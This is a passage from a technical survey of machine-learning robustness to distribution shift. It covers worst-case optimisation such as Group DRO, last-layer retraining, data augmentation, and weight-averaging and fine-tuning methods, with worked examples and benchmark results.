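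$$w_e \propto e^{-d_e/\tau}$$

where a larger $\tau$ spreads the weight more evenly. With $\tau = 1$ and two domains at distances 1 and 2, the weights are 73% and 27%.

The classifiers don't take style as input, so the model can use grass only to decide which country's classifier to rely on, not as evidence for a cow. If all the countries share one rule, the classifiers agree and the method reduces to the invariant case. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy on FMoW, a set of satellite images, and on camera-trap photographs grouped by location.

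The method needs inputs from the target, so it is partly a return to the first view. It also needs many training domains. One term in its error bound shrinks like $(K/E)^{1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions along which styles vary, so with four dimensions and a fixed $K$, halving that term takes 16 times as many domains. Finally, the method assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules. X-rays from two hospitals with identical scanners would look alike, but the hospitals need different classifiers if one records every suspected pneumonia as a case and the other records only confirmed ones. No number of unlabelled X-rays would reveal this difference.

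## The third view: guard against the worst case

A developer may know neither what the target looks like nor which relations will stay constant, but may still be able to list plausible ways in which the data could change. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns such a list into a training objective. It treats the list as a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible distributions, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the model with the smallest loss under whichever member of the set is worst for it:

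$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The inner maximum finds the worst distribution for a given model, and the outer minimum picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss. If the result is 0.2, the expected loss is at most 0.2 under every distribution in the set, so the developer doesn't have to guess which one will occur. A low average loss on the training distribution doesn't guarantee this, because the model could still be almost always wrong about some small group.

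### Choosing the set

Animal and background divide the cow-and-camel pictures into four groups.

| Group | Share in training | Share in use | Error of background rule | Error of shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 47.5% | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Camels on sand | 47.5% | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Cows on sand | 2.5% | 45% | 100% | 20% |
| Camels on grass | 2.5% | 45% | 100% | 20% |

Let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of these groups. The error under a mixture is a weighted average of the four group errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and a mixture containing only the worst group reaches it. The inner maximum is therefore the worst-group error, which is 100% for the background rule and 20% for the shape rule. No rule based on these two clues can have a worst-group error below 20%, because among pictures with grass, only shape separates cows from camels, and the error rates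 for the two animals add up to at least 40%, so at least one of them is 20% or more.

The tradeoff for this protection is that the shape rule's error rate on the training distribution is 15 percentage points higher than the background rule's. In use, it is 10 points higher than the reversed background rule's would be.

Guarding against a smaller set of distributions can change which rule is better. If the background is sure to match between 85% and 95% of the time, the background rule is wrong at most 15% of the time, which makes it the better choice.

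A larger set is not always safer. Suppose that $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible selection of 20% of the training distribution, regardless of group. This version is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The worst selection for the shape rule consists entirely of its mistakes, so its worst-case error is 100%. The background rule is wrong on only 5% of all pictures, so at most a quarter of any selection can be mistakes. The background rule therefore has the lower worst-case error, and changing the 20% to another share never makes the shape rule's lower. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn that very general sets can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible distributions. They instead define groups using prior knowledge of a suspected spurious correlation.

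### Group DRO step by step

Sagawa and colleagues tested their method, Group DRO, on two image datasets that have since become standard. They built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender is the misleading attribute. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

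Each combination of label and attribute is a group, so both datasets have four. The model never receives the group as an input, so nobody has to know it when the model is in use. Training starts with an equal weight $q_g$ for every group and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, then a random example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
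4. Adjust the model's parameters by an ordinary gradient step, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and a model that follows the background has a loss of 2 in each mismatched group and 0.1 in each other group. If those losses stayed the same, 100 updates per group would raise the weight of each mismatched group from 25% to 43% and lower the weight of each other group to 7%. In practice, the model improves on the heavily weighted groups, and their weights then stop growing. In the experiments, a pass through the data took less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

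Importance weighting, by contrast, fixes the weights in advance. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with a version of importance weighting that samples all groups equally often, and tuned both on validation data with group labels. They also included MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In this dataset, negation words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction.

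| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the images, but it did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised the rarest group. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some fixed weights give the same model as DRO, but finding them means solving the DRO problem first. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such weights may not exist.

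### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Those results depend on preventing the network from fitting every training example. With the usual settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks classified essentially all the training images correctly, including those in the rarest group. The worst-group training loss was then close to zero, which left almost nothing for DRO to reduce. Changing the groups' weights then has little effect, for much the same reason that the effect of Byrd and Lipton's weights faded.

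The next table gives test accuracy with the standard L2 penalty on large parameters and with one 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong.

| Penalty and method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Standard, Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong, ordinary training | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
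| Strong, Group DRO | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Strong, Group DRO with size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

With the standard penalty, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The network classified every blond man in the training set correctly but most of those in the test set incorrectly, so its failure on that group was overfitting in the strict sense. The group is so small that these errors barely affect average accuracy, but a shift that made blond men common would expose the overfitting. Overfitting and distribution shift therefore can't be treated separately here.

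Without Group DRO, a strong penalty lowers accuracy on the worst group. The network can no longer fit every example, and ordinary training gives up accuracy where doing so reduces the average least. Its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds *training* images fell to 35.7%, while Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the penalty. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 86.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 88.3% on that of CelebA, compared with 6.7% and 25.0% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped.

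The model still overfits small groups more than large ones. Under the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. The size adjustment in the last row of the table accounts for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples. With $C = 2$, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, it adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for a group of 3,498 images.

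### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, on the assumption that ordinary training doesn't teach it the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this assumption is often wrong. They trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then tested them on normal images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

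| Training images | Worst group, normal images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even a network that had never seen a waterbird on land could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without any backgrounds. It had learned what birds look like, but it gave the background too much weight when the background didn't match the bird.

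The cow example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network's next-to-last layer computes two features, $s$ for shape and $b$ for background, each +1 for cow and −1 for camel. The last layer takes their weighted sum. On the training distribution, the best weights (in log-odds) are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ for shape and $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ for background, so the network classifies by background whenever the two features disagree. In a set with equal numbers from all four groups, the background carries no information about the label, so its best weight is 0. The best shape weight is still 1.39, so changing the background weight alone makes the network classify by shape.

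Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, applies this idea in three stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data, with no group labels.
2. Run a small held-out set, with equal numbers from each group, through the network and record the features from its next-to-last layer.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to those features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

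The method repeats the last stage on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as with Group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 74.7%, three points below Group DRO. The method needs group labels only for the held-out set, and fitting the new layer takes minutes even for 1.2 million images.

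The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have had good bird features from the start. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results with networks that had not been pretrained, using images that stack a digit on top of a second picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks based their predictions only on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the right answer when the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less successful when the network had to tell cars from trucks, which is far harder than reading the digit.

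Refitting only the last layer is also limited because it can only reweight the features the network already computes. When an object's texture and shape conflict, networks trained on ImageNet mostly classify by texture, and the one in this study classified by shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised that to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

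### When nobody has labelled the groups

Most datasets don't come with group labels, so several methods use a first model's mistakes instead. A model that relies on the background is wrong mainly about cows on sand and camels on grass, so its errors help identify the minority groups. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the training examples the network got wrong. Automatic feature reweighting refits only the last layer, with more weight on examples where the first model gave the true label a low probability.

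Much of the apparent success of these methods came from group labels. They train without these labels, but their published results usually rely on a validation set that has them, which researchers use to choose the settings. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without that validation set. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 81.1% to 48.3%, below the 57.6% from ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it fell from 86.7% to 71.2%.

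Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, corrects the model's last layer. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the true label and $\gamma$ sets how much more the examples with low $p$ count. It then finds the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and adjusts the model's output only along those directions. With settings chosen by accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires no group labels, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. Without the restriction to a few directions, the Waterbirds figure fell to 82.0%. The method can go wrong when $p$ is low for reasons unrelated to the example's group, such as a labelling mistake.

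*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without identifying groups. A penalty on large weights favours features that vary a lot. If the background feature has ten times the standard deviation of the shape feature, a weight one tenth as large has the same effect on the output, and its squared penalty is one hundredth as large. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. Whitening the features before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The method helps only if the misleading features are the highly variable ones, and MultiNLI's negation words may not be. Negation words may also be partly useful for judging whether one sentence follows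 from another.

Developers can also guess the groups and then use a method that needs them, but the guesses can be poor. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy, which computes a heat map of the pixels behind each prediction and groups similar maps. It worked almost perfectly on artificial images of squares, where the misleading clue was the brightness of the background. On tissue images from two hospitals, it sometimes picked out a black bar across a few images instead of the difference in colour between the hospitals. On a version of CelebA, it sorted faces by background colour instead of gender. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to mark clusters by hand on a plot, which is harder for someone who doesn't already know what the misleading clue is.

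Group DRO can do harm when its list of groups is incomplete. Suppose there are three groups of equal size and only the first two are listed. One model has errors of 10%, 30% and 20% on the three groups, and another has errors of 20%, 20% and 45%. Group DRO picks the second model because its worst listed error is lower, although it is much worse on the third group and on average. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any division into groups includes at least one group whose omission has one of two effects. Either ordinary training becomes optimal for the remaining groups, or Group DRO can have a solution that is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training.

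The proof doesn't show that such harm is common. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Gourabathina and colleagues gave group DRO only one identity category at a time, such as comments that mention Muslims. It still scored 63% to 67% on the worst of all the groups, compared with 48% for ordinary training. So an incomplete list can be much better than none, at least when the groups on it resemble the missing ones.

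### Eight examples in a group

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, and in many medical datasets it would have fewer. Delzer and Bender tested several methods with only 800 training and 200 validation images. In most of their datasets, a misleading clue matched the label 98% of the time, which left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. They trained small networks from scratch and then tried to correct them. Each cell below gives accuracy averaged equally over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy.

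| Dataset and misleading clue | Uncorrected | New last layer | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| CelebA hair colour, gender | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
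| Follicles, size | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

RR-ClArC finds the direction in feature space that corresponds to the misleading clue and penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD makes copies of images, altered so that the network's decision changes. It then asks a teacher for the true label of each copy and adds the copies whose true label is unchanged to the training set.

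On CelebA, neither a new last layer nor Group DRO helped much. The new last layer did well on Follicles, a set of microscope images whose smallest group had 93 training examples. Overfitting explains part of the difference. Delzer and Bender had no spare data, so they fitted the new layer to 32 images that the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended held-out data for this reason. Group DRO also started from a network that had memorised its training set, whereas Sagawa and colleagues applied it from the beginning of training on the task. The study is good evidence that these methods struggle to repair a finished model with so little data, but weaker evidence about how well they could work if used from the start of training or with a pretrained network.

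CFKD's lead also calls for some caution. Bender is one of its developers, and in these experiments a network trained on balanced data stood in for the human expert as teacher. The other methods had no comparable source of information about the minority groups. On a second version of the hospital data, in which only one group was rare, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy, while training a new last layer raised it from 75.4% to 81.8%.

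Two validation images per minority group were too few to choose settings reliably for any method that used them. A model that guesses on such a group has a 25% chance of getting both images right, so about five out of 20 such models would appear perfect. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong. In one CelebA experiment, the setting with the best validation score did not do best on the test set. Better training methods can't solve this problem, because the developer still has to recognise which model is better.

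### What the protection costs on average

Worst-group training usually lowers average accuracy when the test data have the same mixture of groups as the training data. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, Group DRO lowered the average from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, refitting the last layer lowered the average by about four percentage points on both datasets, but by less than one point on MultiNLI.

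Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far the mixture may change. For the cows and camels, the shape rule is wrong 20% of the time regardless of the mixture, while the background rule is wrong whenever the background doesn't match the animal. The shape rule is therefore better only if backgrounds match less than 80% of the time. A developer who expects the match rate to stay above that has no reason to guard against the worst case, unless errors on the rare groups are especially serious, as they may be when the groups are patients.

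A group can also have the highest loss because its labels are wrong, rather than because the model has neglected it. If a third of the labels in one group are wrong, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, and Group DRO keeps shifting weight towards it. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) describes a related problem early in training, when Group DRO overfitted noisy minority examples. Using equal group weights for the first two passes through the training data prevented this, and leaving out those passes reduced performance on Waterbirds by about 4.8%.

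Their full method changes the data as well as the objective. It cuts out each bird, uses an image generator to create four new backgrounds around it, and trains the network to give similar features to the same bird in different surroundings before applying Group DRO. This raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% with ordinary training to 92.5%, and average accuracy from 91.6% to 95.4%. The averages in different papers are not directly comparable. Kirichenko and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, which gives ordinary training an average of 98.1% on the same benchmark. An average that counts the rare groups more heavily will show a smaller drop in accuracy when a method protects those groups.

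## The fourth view: train broadly and fine-tune with care

Supporters of a fourth view mostly keep ordinary training but change the data. They argue that a model becomes robust by learning general features from large and varied data, not through a special objective, and that fine-tuning the model for a particular task should change those features as little as possible.

Some results from earlier sections fit this view. Features pretrained on ImageNet worked well on tissue images from an unseen hospital, and networks that relied on backgrounds in Waterbirds had still learned what the birds look like. Schmidt also describes a comparison of more than 200 image models, many trained with special methods for robustness. On ImageNet-V2, only training on far more data raised accuracy above the level expected from a model's ordinary ImageNet score, and the gain was small.

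### How variety weakens a shortcut

Varied training data cover more inputs, so a model trained on both photographs and sketches doesn't have to extrapolate from one to the other. They can also make a shortcut less predictive. Suppose we add cow-and-camel pictures from places where the background matches the animal only half the time. If these make up a fraction $m$ of the training set, the background matches in a share $0.95(1-m)+0.5m$ of all the pictures. This falls below the 80% reliability of shape once $m$ exceeds one third. The most accurate rule on the training data is then to follow shape, and a model learns it through ordinary training, without group labels or penalties. The error in use drops from 90% to 20%.

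More pictures from the same places don't have this effect. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, analysed a linear model in which every domain has its own values of $p$ attributes. For a camera trap, these might include the habitat, which helps to predict the species, and the number of trees in view, which doesn't. With few cameras, some of the irrelevant attributes will match the label by chance. Let $E$ be the excess error of a model that ignores all the attributes, and $D$ the number of training domains. If $D < p$, the average excess error of ordinary training in new domains is at least

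$$E\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

even with unlimited pictures from each domain. In their simulations, 5 attributes were useful and 500 were irrelevant. With 200 domains, the formula gives at least 60% of $E$. If the developer could randomise the 500 irrelevant attributes, the model would have only five to learn about, and another of their bounds puts its excess error at no more than about 6% of $E$.

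### Data augmentation, and when it matches the shift

Data augmentation adds artificial variety by training the model on altered copies of the examples, with the labels unchanged. Gao and colleagues altered only what they believed to be irrelevant. They pasted each camera-trap animal onto a background from another camera that had recorded the same species, varied the stain colours of tissue images, and pasted bird calls into other recordings from the same region. On the tissue images, accuracy at the test hospital was 90.5%, against 75.3% for the best alternative they tried. The average score across species rose from 33.3% to 36.5% for animals and from 31.8% to 37.8% for birds.

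Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera gave only 34.7%, and ignoring the region of the bird recordings gave 33.7%. Habitat differs from camera to camera, but it helps identify the animal at all of them. For example, wild elephants don't live in Guatemala. A method that removes everything that varies between domains loses this information. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) builds on the same distinction between useful and spurious domain features.

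Developers who don't know what will vary often use a broad mixture of alterations instead. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined when this works. They described each alteration $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a type of corruption is then

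$$d = \min_{a}\ \big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $a$ runs over samples from the scheme and $c$ over examples of the corruption. Only the closest sample matters. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6. Overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, for example, and it helped with motion blur, while changing colours did not.

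So augmentation methods may score well on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues chose ten corruptions that are unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network trained with default augmentation.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
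| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lost most of its advantage on the new corruptions, while AugMix, which blends several different alterations, kept more than half. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. Training on a wider range of corruptions also seems to reduce accuracy on each one only slightly. In an experiment that mixed noise and blur, error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the training images had noise.

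### Averaging parameters along training

Another group of methods averages the parameters of several versions of a network. One argument for averaging concerns flat minima, where the training loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. Suppose the loss rises by $50d^2$ at a distance $d$ from a sharp minimum and by $0.5d^2$ at the same distance from a flat one. If a shift in the data moves both minima by 0.1 and the parameters stay the same, the loss rises by 0.5 in the sharp case and 0.005 in the flat case.

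Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, turned this idea into a bound. For $I$ training domains $P_i$ and a loss between 0 and 1, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

$$R_{\text{use}}(\theta) \;<\; \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta) \;+\; \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(P_i,P_{\text{use}})$$

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the parameters $\theta$, which is small in a flat region. The second measures how far each training domain is from the new one. If a new hospital's images are perfectly distinguishable from the training images, the second term equals 1, the largest possible loss, and the bound is uninformative. Because of this limit, and because the bound also requires one labelling rule to hold everywhere, the case for the method rests on experiments.

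SWAD works as follows:

1. Start from a pretrained network and train it in the ordinary way on all the training domains, checking the loss on validation images from those domains.
2. When the validation loss stops improving, start recording the parameters after every training step.
3. Stop recording when the validation loss stays well above its level at the start of recording (30% above it on most of the datasets).
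4. Use the average of all the recorded parameters as the final network.

Across five standard benchmarks, SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with a published 63.3% for ordinary training. When Cha and colleagues reran ordinary training, with three times as many steps on the largest benchmark, it averaged 64.2%, so 2.7 points is a fairer estimate of the gain.

Better accuracy on familiar domains does not explain SWAD's gains on new ones. On PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, an augmentation called CutMix raised accuracy on familiar domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on new ones from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD improved both, to 97.7% and 87.1%. It is less clear whether flatness is the reason. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains for flat minima directly, made no significant difference on the new domains of PACS, and combining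 it with SWAD lowered the five-benchmark average to 65.5%. Cha and colleagues suspect that sharpness-aware minimisation makes the networks that SWAD averages too similar. If so, averaging helps partly because it combines different models.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning usually updates every parameter of a pretrained network. Linear probing instead freezes the features and trains only the last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that full fine-tuning can do better than linear probing on familiar data but much worse on unfamiliar data.

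A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the right answer is $x_1+x_2$. The network computes one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a last-layer parameter $v$. Pretraining has already learned the ideal feature, $b_1=b_2=1$, but every fine-tuning example has $x_2=0$. Fine-tuning therefore leaves $b_2$ at 1 while $b_1$ and $v$ change together. With very small gradient steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays constant, which determines where training ends.

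| Training | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Final $b_2$ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All parameters, $v$ starts at 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| All parameters, $v$ starts at 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 2.85 |

The correct output is 1 in both columns. Full fine-tuning fits the familiar input perfectly by changing half of the feature, and the last layer then no longer suits the other half. Stopping early doesn't help, because $v$ moves from 0 to 0.79, or from 3 to 2.85, without passing through 1.

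Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. Suppose the new inputs vary in directions absent from the training data, and some mild further conditions hold. Then, as the pretrained features approach perfection, the out-of-distribution loss of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of full fine-tuning, no matter when fine-tuning stops. Full fine-tuning typically does better than linear probing on held-out data from the training distribution, so its failure on the new inputs is not overfitting in the strict sense.

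The damage in the example comes from a bad starting value for $v$. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the last layer first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tune all the layers. In the example, the first stage already gives $v=1$, so the second has nothing to correct. They compared the three methods on six training sets and ten shifted test sets, choosing all settings by in-distribution accuracy.

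| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen using out-of-distribution test data, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone.

Freezing the features beats full fine-tuning only when the shift is large and the features are good. On the new CIFAR-10 images of Recht and colleagues, which differ little from the originals, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and training only the last layer scored 82.7%. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning also scored higher on a larger shift, 71% to 66%. The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of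 unfamiliar ones, much less than the linear example suggests. But the two-stage method moved both about a twentieth as far, as the theory predicts.

### Mixing the pretrained and fine-tuned models

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with text from images and captions on the web. It can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying a picture without further training, by picking the caption that fits best from options such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". CLIP loses little accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet, though it may have seen similar images before, as discussed in a later section.

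Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, looked for a way to fine-tune CLIP without losing that robustness. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then mixes the old parameters $\theta_0$ with the new ones $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the average over five shifted test sets, which include sketches, artworks and objects in unusual settings.

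| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Here, fine-tuning started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier rather than a random last layer, and accuracy under shift still fell by almost five points. Starting with a reasonable last layer therefore doesn't always protect the features.

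The mixed model does better than either original model on both measures. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, mixing the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Suppose the fine-tuned model favours the right class of a photograph by 4 points and the zero-shot model favours a wrong one by 1. The average favours the right class by 1.5. On a sketch, the zero-shot model may be the one that favours the right class by the larger margin. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident under shift.

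When fine-tuning changes all the layers, this argument no longer applies exactly, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts at $\theta_0$ and seems, for reasons nobody has fully explained, to stay in a region where accuracy remains high all along the straight line to $\theta_1$.

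Mixing also makes it easier to choose settings. Two learning rates gave accuracies 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the better one. The value $\alpha=0.5$ was close to the best in most experiments. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on six further shifts by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points.

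Many pretrained models have no zero-shot classifier. For these models, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) combines the two remedies by mixing a model in which only the last layer has changed with one fine-tuned in two stages. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to language models and reports gains on mathematics problems.

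### Model soups

Developers usually fine-tune many versions of a model with different settings and keep only the one with the best validation score. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average the versions' parameters instead. A uniform soup includes every version. To make a greedy soup, they consider the versions in order of validation accuracy, starting with the highest, and add each one only if the averaged model's accuracy doesn't fall.

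They fine-tuned 72 versions of a small CLIP model on ImageNet, and the greedy soup kept five of them.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best version | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Averaged outputs of all versions | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The two best versions differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift, which again shows that a validation score can be a poor guide to robustness. The greedy soup performs nearly as well as averaging the outputs of all 72 versions, but it requires running only one network. Soups can fail when high learning rates move the versions' weights too far apart, though the greedy recipe tends to leave such versions out.

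### Which gains last with stronger models

Some of these methods add less when the pretrained model is better. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the hospital data, accuracy at the test hospital was already 96.0%, and varying the stain colours raised it to 97.1%. On a much larger network than the small CLIP model, the greedy soup raised accuracy under shift from 84.4% to 85.0%. But mixing with the pretrained parameters raised accuracy under shift by more than seven points over plain fine-tuning, even for BASIC-L, a stronger model of the same type as CLIP. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) still list SWAD among the methods with state-of-the-art results on the standard benchmarks.

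But the gains from protecting pretrained features are least dependable where the shift is largest. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, scoring each by how far its images and class names are from ImageNet's. The higher the score, the worse the model did after fine-tuning (correlation −0.76). All the robust fine-tuning methods they compared performed about equally well on the nearer datasets, but their own method did significantly better than the others on the more distant ones. It adds generated images in 512 artificial styles, and trains the network to recognise the style while keeping that information out of the classification.

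### Dependence on the pretraining data

Critics object that this approach offers no guarantee and works only if the pretraining data happened to contain something like the new setting. Kumar and colleagues' theory explicitly assumes something similar, that the pretrained features suit both the training distribution and the new one. Methods from the other views also rest on assumptions. But a developer can at least compare relations across the available domains or list the groups to protect, whereas few can search the billions of images used to pretrain a model.

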